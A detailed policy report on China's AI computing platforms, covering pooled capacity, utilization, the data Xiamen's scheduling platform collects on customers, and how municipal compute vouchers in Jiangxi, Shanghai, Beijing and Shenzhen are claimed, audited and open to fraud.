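Shanghai shows a similar difference on a smaller scale. *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the city had more than 120,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity and its municipal platform managed nearly 20,000. The platform also lists machines outside the city, so it probably manages less than a sixth of Shanghai's own capacity. In July 2025 its 18,000 PFLOPS included capacity in Karamay, in Xinjiang, and in Changsha, the capital of Hunan, though the academy's 2025 report doesn't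 say how much.

Capacity listed on a platform has not necessarily been sold. The table compares the capacity on several platforms with the business they have reported, using figures from the academy's architecture report, its 2025 report, and 米 (2026), in *河北3个行业节点入选！首批国家算力互联互通行业节点创建培育名单发布*. All of the platforms draw on machines across the country except the Wuxi platform, which is run for one city.

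| Platform | Capacity connected | Business to date |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators' trial networks | over 60,000 PFLOPS | over 16 million card-hours, 7 million users |
| Xiong'an industry node (Hebei) | over 30,000 PFLOPS | over 900 million yuan |
| Wuxi city platform | 3,555 PFLOPS | 24 million yuan, 17 companies |

If the telecom operators' capacity consisted of A100s, there would be about 190,000 of them, enough to supply 16 million card-hours in three and a half days. At full rated speed, those card-hours would total about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of a training run of 10^26 operations. There were 7 million users, so most were presumably renting cloud desktops or phones.

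Both platforms' sales also look small next to their capacity. At Jiuzhang Yunji's price of 18 yuan for an hour of A100-level computing, Wuxi's sales would pay for about five days' use of its whole pool, and Xiong'an's for about three weeks. At half that price, the periods would double. Neither platform's sales figures come with a starting date, so they can't be used to calculate a utilization rate.

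Guizhou is the exception, as its provincial platform reported more than 10 billion yuan of compute trading in 2024. At the same price, that would rent about 63,000 A100s for a year. Either Guizhou does far more business than the others or its total includes contracts that buyers and sellers would have signed without the platform. The architecture report repeats the province's figure without breaking it down.

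MIIT's "computing supermarket" has more than 10,000 enterprise users and over 200 providers, but no volumes have been published for it. Many such marketplaces target small customers. One of them, NCMatch, opened a walk-in service hall in Beijing for small and medium-sized users in January 2026, according to the Shijingshan District People's Government's *Buying Computing Power Like Shopping in a Supermarket* (2026).

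Local targets mostly concern capacity as well. Chongqing plans to increase "schedulable" AI compute from 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027, and the number of companies using compute from 2,000 to 10,000 over the same period. The city set no target for hours rented or jobs completed, so it could reach 100,000 PFLOPS with much of that capacity idle.

### Idle chips during a shortage

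Pooling is useful only if there is spare capacity. The academy's 2025 report found that utilization varied widely among AI computing centers and was lowest at those led by local governments or state-owned companies. The report attributes this to a habit of prioritizing construction over operation. Exceptions include a center in Ningbo that reported more than 80 percent utilization and one in the small city of Lichuan that was over 80 percent full within three months.

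Pooling can raise utilization, according to Sugon, which sells it. Sugon's Cao Zhiguang told Xinhua that scheduling across centers had taken the National Supercomputing Internet from under 50 percent utilization to full load. "Full load" presumably means that every chip had a job. The chips can't all have run at their rated speed, since the academy considers 40 to 50 percent of rated speed good for a training cluster.

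Other companies can't get enough chips. Tang Daosheng, a senior executive at Tencent, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that Tencent had long been somewhat short of compute. Its capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, below its target, which its president attributed mainly to a limited supply of GPUs. A month later, Dong Longfei of the chip maker Moore Threads told 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, that demand exceeded supply. Unlike Tencent, which buys chips, Moore Threads has a commercial interest in saying so.

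Both accounts can be true, because idle chips are often in the wrong place or too few at any one site. A center of 100 PFLOPS has the equivalent of about 320 A100s. The academy considers that enough to adapt an existing model or answer users' questions, but thinks training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 chips or more. It says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for 100 days. Matching that number of chips would take nearly 80 centers of 100 PFLOPS, all free at once and working as a single machine.

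The shortage also affects which chips are offered on the platforms. An owner with a waiting list of customers doesn't need a broker, so the capacity on offer is probably skewed toward chips that were already hard to rent out.

### Why a large training run is hard to move

Sending a whole training run to a distant center is much easier than splitting one run between several centers, and already happens. According to the compute-services report, a start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a large model on machines in Guizhou, which it reached through Shenzhen's city platform.

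For a run like this, the customer has to send the training data once. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 144 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver in about 32 hours. Sending 10 petabytes of video over the same line would take three months. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang Yunji told China Securities Journal that the yearly rent for a dedicated line had fallen from more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000.

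The software may be a bigger obstacle than the data. Chinese centers use chips from Nvidia, Huawei and many smaller makers, each with its own programming tools. The compute-services report warns that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can mean rewriting large amounts of code. A customer whose program runs on Nvidia chips may have no use for an idle Huawei cluster, even at a low price. An identifier shows the type of chip before anyone signs a contract, but the program may still need rewriting to run on it.

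Splitting one run is harder because the chips have to exchange data throughout training. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change, then the groups average their results before starting the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each exchange involves about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. An 800-gigabit-per-second link would take 1.4 seconds to carry this, while a 10-gigabit link would take nearly two minutes, during which expensive chips could sit idle.

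More bandwidth cannot remove the delay that distance adds. Light in a fiber takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 300 kilometers, compared with a few microseconds between machines in one building. This delay hardly matters for an exchange that happens once every few seconds. But very large models are also split across the chips within each group, and those chips may exchange data thousands of times per step, so engineers try to keep that traffic inside one site.

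Telecom companies have shown that they can split a training run across data centers under good conditions. China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers and kept at least 95 percent of a single cluster's performance, according to the academy's 2025 report. China Mobile and its partners reported more than 98 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model, using 800-gigabit links. Each demonstration was under one operator's control, which is very different from combining spare chips from unrelated owners. The academy's January 2026 architecture report described training across centers as still in short-distance trials, with high costs and complex technology.

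Mixing chips makes the problem worse, because at each exchange the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly to match. The action plan nevertheless calls for training on mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips. This is demanding, and an official list of research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, sets a 2026 target of running training stably for at least 30 days on a 10,000-chip system that supports several types of hardware, with no more than 5 percent of the time lost.

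Manufacturers are packing more chips into one machine. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a system of 1,024 AI chips that 杨 describes as working like a single computer, and Sugon presented a cluster of 100,000. Developers who can get access to machines like these have less reason to link distant centers.

Fang expects developers who do need several sites to combine them on their own. Because it cares most about cost, a company building a foundation model could rent some compute from Jiuzhang Yunji and some from a competitor, connect the two over a fast private network and divide the work with its own software. Each supplier would then see only its own part of the training run, and the whole run would be visible from a node only if both rentals went through it.

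## What a city platform collects about customers

Some city platforms collect far more than the national register does, including customers' names and hourly readings of how busy their rented chips were. The most detailed public example comes from Xiamen, in Fujian province. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for the city's compute scheduling platform, lists every field that programmers have to fill in when they connect a computing center to the platform.

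Xiamen is useful mainly as an example of what a Chinese city can ask customers for, because its computing capacity is small. China Daily (2026) put the city's public capacity at 2,660 PFLOPS in April 2026, or about 0.1 percent of the national total. That equals about 8,500 Nvidia A100s, a third of the number OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. More than 2,200 PFLOPS came through one site, the Siming Intelligent Computing Center, which the district government developed with China Mobile.

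### What a computing center sends

Centers send two kinds of report, one every day and the other about contracts. The daily report has nine parts.

| Part of the daily report | What the center sends |
|---|---|
| Resource pools | ID and name of each pool |
| AI servers | ID, name and pool, number of processors and cores, memory |
| Storage servers | ID, name, pool and capacity |
| AI cards | ID, server, brand, model and rated speed of every card |
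| Customers | Name, unified social credit code and industry |
| Compute rented | PFLOPS per customer that day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Sales | PFLOPS sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers that month |
| Center status | Share of AI chips, processors, memory and storage in use |
| Customer activity | 24 hourly sets of readings for each customer |

The card list is the most laborious part. If the Siming center used only the Huawei training card in the document's example, which is rated at 280 trillion operations per second, its list would have about 7,900 entries. Another example in the document groups cards by model and gives only the quantity of each, so an earlier draft may have required less detail. Under the current version, a center with smuggled Nvidia chips would have to list each one by model.

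The unified social credit code is an 18-character number that identifies a registered organization in China. Officials can use it to tell apart companies with similar names and to look up a customer in the business registry. The industry field is much less precise. It holds one of 20 letters from the national classification of industries, and an AI developer would probably have the letter I, as all telecom and software companies do.

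### One customer's day

The center sends customer data in three lists, which the platform can join using the credit code. The table shows what the lists would contain for an invented company on one day, though it includes only two of the 24 hours.

| Line | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Xiamen Example Vision | The organization that rents the chips |
| Credit code | 91350200EXAMPLE001 | Its official identity number |
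| Industry | I | Information transmission, software and IT services |
| Date | 2026-03-10 | The day the figures describe |
| Compute rented | 100 P | Combined rated speed of the chips it rents |
| Chinese chips | 60 P | The part from Chinese manufacturers |
| Nvidia chips | 40 P | The part from Nvidia |
| Hour 3 | AI chips 91%, processors 35%, memory 50%, storage 40%, AI-chip memory 88%, network 62% | How busy the rented equipment was at night |
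| Hour 15 | AI chips 93%, processors 36%, memory 50%, storage 41%, AI-chip memory 88%, network 60% | The same readings in the afternoon |

The document calls the field "compute usage" (算力使用量) but defines it as the total the customer rents, so the figure of 100 P would stay the same even if every chip sat idle all day. The split below it has only two categories, neither of which covers chips from AMD or any other foreign maker.

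The hourly lines are better evidence of what the customer did. The invented company's chips were as busy at night as in the afternoon, whereas a service that people use during office hours would normally slow down overnight. In the Xiamen document's sample data, one customer's chip use peaks at 95 percent in hour 10 and falls to 45 percent in hour 24. Steady use fits a training run, but it also fits a company working through a large backlog of video.

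The sample code stamps each report with the previous day's date, so officials would normally see a customer's activity a day late, even though one part of the report is titled "real-time status" (实时状态).

### What the contracts add

For each contract, the center reports the contract number, the customer's name and credit code, the signing date, the value, the start and end dates, the intended use, and a free-text description. It also uploads files whose names begin with the contract number. The document doesn't specify which files, but they presumably include the signed contract. If so, they could contain much more than the form, such as the number of chips and the technical terms of the lease.

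The form has no field for the amount of compute, but officials can get that from the daily report. If the invented company signed a one-year contract for 25 million yuan and rented 100 P throughout the year, it would be paying about 9 yuan per hour of A100-level computing, half of Jiuzhang Yunji's list price. Officials could use the same calculation to spot implausibly priced contracts, which would be useful in a city that subsidizes compute.

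When a customer has several contracts at the same center, the platform can't match the chips to the contract they were used for, because the daily report has no contract number.

The center chooses the intended use from 13 codes, each with "smart" in its Chinese name: transport, manufacturing, health care, government services, finance, education, culture and tourism, cities, commerce, supply chains, agriculture, the ocean and industrial parks. The list suits a city that wants to know which local industries are adopting AI, but a company training a general-purpose language model fits none of the categories, and there is no "other" option. The free-text description might explain what such a company does, but a center could equally write "AI services" there.

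### What is missing

The Xiamen form has no field for a model's name or for whether the customer is training a model or running an existing one. It also doesn't record when individual jobs start and end, or the total number of operations performed. Someone could estimate a ceiling for that total from the compute rented and the hours (100 P for a day is at most 8.6 × 10^21 operations), but the center doesn't report one.

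The platform's data also don't show which cards a customer is using. Each card in the inventory belongs to a server and each server to a pool, but the customer lists contain no card, server or pool numbers. If all the Chinese chips at a center were the 280-trillion-operation Huawei card, the invented company's 60 P would come to about 214 cards. At a center with several models of Chinese chip, officials could only guess the number. They also wouldn't know whether the customer's chips were all in one cluster, which matters a great deal for training.

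The platform's data can also omit customers who rent chips through a reseller. The center reports the organization that rents from it. If that organization is a cloud company that rents the chips out again, its customers appear only if the cloud company reports them separately.

Several fields in the specification are less informative than their names suggest. For a card's rated speed, the center has to enter the manufacturer's figure, or the top of the range if the manufacturer gives one. The specification doesn't state a numerical precision, so one center could report 16-bit speeds and another the higher 8-bit ones. Its placeholder examples list the same Huawei card at 280 trillion operations per second in one place and 300 trillion in another, which shows how easily such differences could enter the data.

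The center-wide "usage rate" (使用率) is the share of capacity that customers have rented. In the document's example, a pool of 100 P with 50 P rented has a usage rate of 50 percent. A center could report 100 percent even if its customers were running nothing. The document labels the hourly customer readings "utilization" (利用率) instead, but doesn't define the term. These readings seem to measure actual work, because the sample values rise and fall through the day and a rented share would hardly change from hour to hour.

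Finally, every message must give the pool type as "public". The document doesn't define the word, but it can't mean "government-owned", because the sample pools and servers are named after Baidu. These names are placeholders and don't show that Baidu has connected anything. Xiamen's 2024 notice on AI computing (厦府办规〔2024〕6号) also uses "public" for AI compute built by various owners, which the city wanted to bring under unified scheduling. The word probably means the same as in the national interconnection plan, in which case it would exclude a developer's private cluster.

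### Whether officials could catch a false report

Centers must encrypt their reports and sign them with keys that the platform issues in advance. The platform can use the signature to confirm which center sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the center entered true figures.

Officials could check whether a center's figures are consistent. The compute rented by all customers should add up to the amount sold, and the sold and unsold amounts should together match the ratings on the card list. Officials could also look for customers without contracts, or the reverse. But the same center supplies all of this data, so a careful operator could submit false figures that are consistent. The document's error codes cover problems such as missing fields, bad signatures and unknown pools, but none covers figures that don't add up. The city may run such checks later, using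 other software.

### Shanghai, Guangxi and other places

Shanghai has much more computing capacity than Xiamen but has published a much shorter list of what it wants from suppliers. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and communications administration gave organizations 12 days to apply as "compute ecosystem partners" (算力生态合作伙伴). Suppliers had to agree to report the type and scale of their compute "and other data" (等数据). "Other data" could include customer records, but the call for applications doesn't mention them.

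Shanghai may learn about customers by asking them directly. The same call invited organizations that want to rent compute or use AI models through the platforms. Applicants needed a clear demand for compute and plans to do research or put AI to use, and a review panel would assess their applications. An AI developer that applied might tell the city more about its purpose than it could with Xiamen's 13 codes. However, it would be describing plans, possibly months before carrying them out, and a developer that already has enough compute has little reason to apply.

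Unlike Xiamen's approach, a draft technical standard from Guangxi, a region in southern China, concentrates on computing jobs. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026) would have compute-monitoring platforms collect each job's type, priority and running time, and records of how the system scheduled it. A platform would read core indicators such as the load on AI chips at least once a minute, 60 times as often as in Xiamen. It would keep real-time data for at least three months and historical data for at least a year.

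Of the fields in these local documents, "task type" (任务类型) comes closest to recording training, but the draft doesn't list the types. A platform could use the field to separate training from inference, or only to separate AI jobs from ordinary ones. The draft would also have platforms mask sensitive data, such as people's names and identity-card numbers. It is unclear whether they would also mask company names. If they did, officials in Guangxi would see the type of job but not the customer, the reverse of what officials in Xiamen see.

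The draft deserves only limited weight. It is a working group's discussion text from April 2026, and a federation of e-commerce companies is responsible for it. The space for the names of the drafting organizations is still blank, and the English title, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", is evidently left over from a medical document. But the draft cites the industry ministry's January 2026 notice on automated monitoring and a draft guide to building the national monitoring and scheduling platform, so its writers were at least trying to follow national policy.

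Sichuan's communications society issued a standard in October 2025, *四川省智算中心计算资源调度实施规范*, on how intelligent computing centers schedule their resources, and it is already in force. People's Daily reports that staff at the Horinger data-center cluster in Inner Mongolia use a platform that monitors and schedules compute from several clouds in real time, but the report doesn't mention customer data.

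### Whether centers have to report

China's firmest reporting instructions, such as Shanghai's January 2025 notice and the April survey, concern facilities rather than customers. Local platforms can collect much more, but their legal basis is weaker or unclear.

It is unclear whether computing centers in Xiamen must report this information to the city platform. The specification marks some fields as mandatory, but these are technical items, such as the signature and the time of sending, that the platform needs to accept a message. The document cites no law, sets no deadline for connecting and names no penalty, and the city doesn't appear to have published a separate order that does. Officials could still pressure centers informally, especially the Siming center, which a district government helped to develop. A privately owned center could more easily refuse, or leave out the contracts.

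Shanghai's scheme is voluntary, but partners get introductions to customers and official recommendations. Those that meet the conditions and produce results may also receive money or other policy support. Partnerships should normally last at least a year. The scheme gives suppliers with idle machines good reason to join but offers little to those whose chips are fully booked. The city can also put pressure on suppliers in other ways, such as through its strict safety supervision.

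The Guangxi and Sichuan documents are group standards (团体标准), which associations issue and organizations adopt voluntarily. A government could make one binding by writing it into a contract or a funding rule, but neither document is itself a government order.

A city could make reporting a condition of its subsidies by refunding only compute bought from centers that report. Xiamen's 2024 notice provided up to 50 million yuan a year for companies that bought or rented "eligible" (符合条件的) AI computing services, but it didn't explicitly require reporting to the platform. The notice expired at the end of 2025, weeks after the interface specification appeared. The neighboring city of Quanzhou bases its refund on invoices, and its measures don't mention a platform. A link between subsidies and daily reporting is therefore plausible but unproven in both cities.

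### Whether customer data reaches the national level

No public document shows Xiamen's customer records going to a national agency. The specification covers only the link between computing centers and the city's platform, and its stated purpose is centralized management of computing resources.

The data could travel by several routes. China Daily reported that the Siming center had joined the national computing network and become a "national-level network node". The article doesn't describe any flow of data, and joining may only mean that customers elsewhere can rent the center's chips. The industry ministry's plan for interconnection nodes is a more likely route, because it requires regional nodes to pass "business information" to the national one. The term is undefined, but an order or a contract would fit it.

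The Guangxi draft describes automatic reporting from data centers to a local platform and then to higher-level monitoring nodes. It doesn't specify which data the local platform should pass on and which it should keep, so read literally, it would have the platform pass on task records too. The draft national guide it cites might settle the question, at least for the National Data Administration's platform.

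Official announcements about the national systems concern machines. CCTV's report on the January 2026 notice refers to automated monitoring of "compute resource data" (算力资源数据). The National Data Administration measures its platform's reach by capacity, and People's Daily reported in September 2026 that the platform reached more than 60 percent of the country's compute. The earlier figure of 72 percent covered only intelligent computing, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show a decline. A center can be counted in either percentage without sending any customer names.

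The size of the ministry's archive is little help in working out whether it includes customer data. Three billion records would be enough for an hourly entry on each of more than 340,000 customers for a year, if each entry counted as one record, but ordinary machine readings could also account for that many.

The national level also has some customers, the companies registered with the "computing supermarket" on the China Computing Power Platform, which according to Xinhua also offers access to over 300 large AI models. The platform's operators can presumably see who these companies are and what they order there without any help from a city. Those accounts would not show them what a company rents directly from a center in Xiamen.

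A ministry could also ask Xiamen for a particular company's records, but its officials would first need some reason to think the company was renting chips there.

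## How compute vouchers work and what records they leave

A compute voucher (算力券) refunds part of what an organization pays to rent compute. Local governments fund most vouchers, both to lower costs and to attract AI companies. To collect the money, a company has to prove what it rented and sometimes what it trained. Voucher files can therefore contain details, such as model size, that even Xiamen's platform doesn't request.

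### From application to payment in Jiangxi

Jiangxi, an inland province in the southeast, put its current voucher rules into force on August 6, 2026. Under *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), companies, research institutes and universities registered in the province can claim vouchers for renting AI computing or supercomputing. Applicants must have stayed off the government's list of seriously untrustworthy entities for three years. They also can't belong to the supplier, have built the facility with it or share any other interest with it.

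Suppliers must own or hold the machines and offer "localized" (本地化), specialized and stable service. Those selling AI compute also need a site of "a certain scale", which the rules don't define. The rules explicitly require buyers, but not suppliers, to be registered in Jiangxi, so a center in another province with support staff in Jiangxi might qualify as a supplier.

A claim goes through six steps.

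1. The buyer and the supplier both register on the provincial compute scheduling platform.
2. The buyer uploads the service contract and a signed commitment letter.
3. Once it has used the compute and paid for it, the buyer applies through the platform, adding the settlement details, proof of payment and proof of use.
4. The provincial big data center checks the documents and can ask the supplier to confirm that the deal and the use were real.
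5. The provincial development and reform commission reviews the claim with other departments.
6. The government publishes the result, deals with any objections and pays.

The refund is at most 20 percent of actual spending, with a limit of 1 million yuan per buyer per year and a minimum of 10,000 yuan. At the full rate, a buyer must spend at least 50,000 yuan to get anything and reaches the limit at 5 million. The province normally runs the process once a year and lowers the rate if approved claims exceed the budget, so a company signing a contract can't be sure how much it will get back.

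Both parties have to register on the platform, but the rules don't require it to arrange the rental or measure how the chips were used. "Proof of use" (使用证明) could mean a detailed log or a stamped letter.

Some places apply the discount earlier. In Shenzhen, the buyer pays part of the bill with a voucher, and the supplier later redeems it with the city. China Telecom's cloud arm, 天翼云, automatically applies vouchers to each usage bill on its scheduling platform, up to their remaining balance, and records every deduction. Records like these come from the billing system, so they should be harder to fake than documents a company puts together months later.

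### A worked example from Xiamen

Under Xiamen's expired 2024 notice, companies that spent at least 50,000 yuan a year on AI computing could recover up to 50 percent of that spending. Each company could get at most 1 million yuan a year from the 50-million-yuan budget.

A company that spent 1.2 million yuan adapting a model to inspect factory parts could get back 600,000 yuan. A company that spent 2 million would reach the limit of 1 million, and one that spent 10 million would also get 1 million, or 10 percent of its spending. Fifty companies at the limit would use up the year's budget.

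These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. By the research academy's figures, GPT-4 took 60 million A100-hours to train, which would cost about 1.1 billion yuan at Jiuzhang Yunji's list price of 18 yuan an hour. It would cost 180 million yuan at the 3 yuan per A100-hour that Hangzhou Dianzi University's supercomputing center charges its own staff and students in 2026. Xiamen's maximum payment would have covered between 0.1 and 0.6 percent of the cost, depending on the price.

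GPT-4 is also an old model. A training run of 10^26 operations, at a third of rated speed, would take about 267 million A100-hours and cost 800 million to 4.8 billion yuan at the same prices. Xiamen's entire annual voucher budget would cover 1 to 6 percent of that. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but a 1-million-yuan refund would still not matter to a frontier developer.

### What Shanghai asks about each training job

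Shanghai's vouchers leave the most detailed records. The city allocates 1 billion yuan a year to them, according to GMT8 Press's *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). That is 20 times Xiamen's old budget. 虎嗅网's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gives 600 million yuan, which may be the amount issued rather than allocated.

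The Shanghai economy and informatization commission's call of April 30, 2026 covers organizations that rent AI chips from unrelated suppliers to develop or apply large models and AI agents. They can apply themselves or through their supplier on the municipal platform. Those that apply themselves fill in a list with one line for each computing job. The commission's template includes this example:

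| Field | Example in the template |
|---|---|
| Chip model | A800 |
| Task name | llamapro-1 |
| Model parameters | 9 billion |
| Training data | 25 billion tokens |
| Start | January 5, 2025, 13:20:11 |
| End | February 1, 2025, 18:10:20 |
| Chips used | 56 |
| Chip-days | 1,523.28 |
| Log file | slurm-llamapro.out |
| Remarks | First stage of llamapro training |

The applicant has to bring the log files to the review, along with software for searching them. Reviewers can pick any line and ask to see the matching entry. A separate form asks for the name of each model trained, the purpose of the training and the results.

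Officials could use these fields to estimate training compute in two ways. The first uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 1.35 × 10^21 operations for the example. The second multiplies chip time by rated speed. The A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same rated speed as the A100. At that speed, 1,523 chip-days come to about 4.1 × 10^22 operations, 30 times the first estimate. The commission evidently made up the numbers, but officials would have reason to question a real claim like this. The chips might have been mostly idle, the company might have trained on the same data many times, or one of the figures might be false.

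The template does include a utilization figure, which is the share of rented chip-days that were used. In the full example, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days and uses 88 percent of the chip-days. The figure counts a chip as used for the whole job, however slowly it works, so it would not reveal the problem.

### Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou

Beijing's 2026 application guide (算力券政策申报说明) requires less information about each job, but applicants must submit proof that they have filed or registered their model with the authorities. Officials can use this proof to connect a rental contract to a named model, although registration doesn't show which contract the model was trained under.

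The guide has four tracks, and an organization can apply for only one:

- New-style research institutions working on subjects such as robotics and AI agents can get up to 50 percent, with a limit of 30 million yuan.
- Projects that MIIT has selected, or that follow the city's AI plans, can get 20 percent, up to 5 million yuan, if their compute contracts total at least 20 million.
- Open-source projects can get 20 percent, up to 1 million yuan.
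- Developers of models newly filed or registered since the start of 2026 can get 10 percent, up to 300,000 yuan.

Open-source developers publish their projects on a participating platform, such as Alibaba Cloud or Baidu's cloud, and don't apply for the money themselves. A city agency chooses the winners. The platform, rather than the developers, then sends the city the winners' contracts and details of the compute they used.

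Beijing's E-Town development zone runs a separate scheme with a budget of 100 million yuan a year. Under its guide for the first half of 2026, the scheme covers 30 percent of GPU rental costs, up to 20 million yuan per company, so five companies receiving the maximum would use the whole budget.

Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) calls its subsidy a "training voucher" (训力券). Under the 2025 application guide, a buyer has to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on training or running models. The voucher covers up to 50 percent of a contract, or 60 percent for companies less than a year old. A buyer can apply for up to 10 million yuan a year, up from 3 million in the 2024 guide.

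The bureau's 2026 checklist requires the contract to state the specific training or application work. The 2026 redemption guide requires a supplier redeeming a voucher to submit records of the service and interim results from the model. The guide defines training as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The distinction is useful because fine-tuning adapts an existing model and usually takes far less compute than pre-training, which builds one from scratch. But neither document has a field for the model's size.

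China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* reports that Hangzhou offers combined subsidies of up to 60 percent and has a voucher program worth 10 billion yuan over four years. That would be 2.5 billion yuan a year, far more than Shanghai spends. The 10 billion figure may be a mistranslation of 10亿, which means 1 billion.

| Scheme | Highest rate | Limit per applicant | Evidence about the model |
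|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million yuan a year | Unspecified "proof of use" |
| Shanghai | not given in the 2026 call | not given in the 2026 call | Name, size, training data, job times and logs |
| Beijing | 10–50%, by track | 0.3–30 million yuan, by track | Proof of filing or registration, project report |
| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for new companies | 10 million yuan a year | Description of the training, interim results |

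### The national campaign for smaller companies

In April 2026 MIIT started a campaign to make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized enterprises (工信厅通信〔2026〕14号). The campaign covers AI training and inference and runs through 2028, according to Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026). By then the ministry wants a service that reaches at least 10 of what seem to be 15 industry categories, according to GMT8 Press's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power* (2026).

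The ministry is encouraging suppliers to set aside pools of compute for smaller companies. GMT8 Press's *Encouraging the establishment of dedicated computing power pools* (2026) reports that it also wants telecom operators and others to install small data centers near customers, along with machines that can both train and run models. This equipment suits a factory that wants to adapt an existing model, so even a complete list of the campaign's customers would probably include few companies training a large model from scratch.

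In its June 2026 call for compute partners, Shanghai cites the campaign as one reason for connecting suppliers to the city's platforms. The campaign may therefore give officials more data about machines, even if it reveals little about frontier developers.

### Sham contracts and resale

A signed contract is weak evidence that anyone used the compute. In October 2026, Zhang, Fu and Xu of the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) wrote in *算力大单上演“纸面狂欢”！多数合同“爽约”* that listed companies had announced large compute contracts, which often raised their share prices, and then failed to carry out most of them. Those deals did not involve vouchers, but they help explain why voucher offices ask for invoices, bank records and settlement sheets as well as contracts.

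Even bank records can mislead if the buyer and supplier work together. Suppose two companies with the same owner had signed a 2-million-yuan contract in Xiamen. The buyer could have paid in full, claimed 1 million from the city and quietly got its payment back from the supplier. Every invoice and bank transfer would have been genuine, even if the chips had never run.

The ban on ties between the two companies is meant to prevent this, and Beijing defines it strictly. Neither company can hold any share in the other, even indirectly, and they can't have directors or senior managers in common. Agreements to share revenue or risk also disqualify them. Shanghai's audit template includes the applicant's three largest shareholders, which would help an auditor find a common owner but not detect an arrangement between two friends with no formal connection.

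Huxiu (虎嗅网) warns that companies can inflate their compute use to claim more money. If the supplier is honest, a company that wastes 100 yuan of compute to get back 50 still loses 50. Inflating use becomes profitable when the supplier returns part of the payment, the two agree on an inflated price, or several governments refund the same bill. Beijing therefore limits all public subsidies for one contract to 50 percent of its approved cost and requires the price to be in line with the market. Liaoning, in the northeast, allows companies to combine provincial and local vouchers but caps the total at 30 percent, Yicai reported in October 2026.

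A buyer could also rent subsidized chips and sublet them to someone who doesn't qualify. Shanghai makes applicants promise that they used everything they rented for their own model work, and Shenzhen doesn't let an approved supplier claim vouchers as a customer. E-Town explicitly bans resale and subletting under its separate voucher for using AI models. A reviewer in Shanghai might notice subletting if job names and logs didn't match the applicant's project, but jobs are easy to rename.

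Auditors mostly compare documents. Under Shanghai's template, an accounting firm checks the company's books, contracts and bank statements, and separates the costs by supplier and chip model. The log check adds evidence of actual use, but the applicant provides the logs as text files, which someone could edit. Comparing them with the supplier's metering records would be a better test. Shenzhen could do this, because its 2025 rules require suppliers' platforms to keep usage-metering logs, but the comparison would still fail if the supplier took part in the fraud.

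Shenzhen's audit bureau referred 42 suspected violations involving 178 million yuan to other authorities, according to its August 2026 report on the city's 2025 budget. The report doesn't mention training vouchers, but it notes that the city had reviewed its subsidies to protect fair competition.

### Unspent money and local favoritism

In May 2026, *警惕算力招商内卷*, an article in Xinhua's magazine *Liaowang* (瞭望), warned of a subsidy race between cities. It reported that one manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta copied its neighbors' vouchers although local companies needed little compute, and then couldn't hand them all out. Elsewhere, companies opened branches to qualify for subsidies, and officials eager for investment found it hard to judge whether those companies had anything to offer. The article doesn't name the cities or companies, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

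Wuxi may also have had trouble spending its voucher budget. 现代快报 (2024) reported that the city planned to issue 50 million yuan of vouchers a year. Refunding all 24 million yuan of business on the city's compute platform would have used less than half of one year's budget. However, companies may have claimed for compute they rented outside the platform.

Some companies that want vouchers can't get them. According to a commentary on Huxiu (虎嗅网), one district of Wuhan requires revenue of at least 5 million yuan in the previous year or a team of at least 20 people, which excludes most small start-ups. The commentary adds that many AI companies pay mainly for access to other companies' models, so they have little use for a voucher that only covers renting chips.

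Supplier rules tend to favor local companies and large centers. Shenzhen accepts only companies that operate in the city or have a branch there and can provide at least 300 PFLOPS, the equivalent of about 960 A100s. Liaoning requires at least 50 PFLOPS and registration on the provincial platform. Officials have good reason to prefer suppliers they can inspect, but a company in Shenzhen has less reason to rent cheaper chips in Gansu if only an approved supplier can accept its voucher. This works against the purpose of a national network. 虎嗅网 points out that the cost of adapting software to a subsidized local platform can cancel out the discount.

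The money doesn't necessarily help the suppliers either. An executive at a local state-owned company told *Liaowang* that its computing center existed partly to help the government attract investment. The subsidies went to users, and the center's income covered its running costs but not the depreciation on its equipment.

### Whether vouchers change anything

Most of the evidence on the vouchers' effects comes from forecasts and interviews. In Wuxi, a software company in the clothing group Hongdou expected vouchers to save it about 2 million yuan a year while it developed AI models for clothing recommendations and textile production. The company was already working on the models, so the forecast doesn't show that the subsidy led to any additional training.

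Yao Feng, a vice president at a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai, told *Liaowang* that companies need business opportunities more than compute subsidies. Industry officials in several Yangtze delta cities wanted guidance on how to assess whether vouchers work and are still needed. Jiangxi's rules call for annual performance reviews, but its scheme is too new to have produced much.

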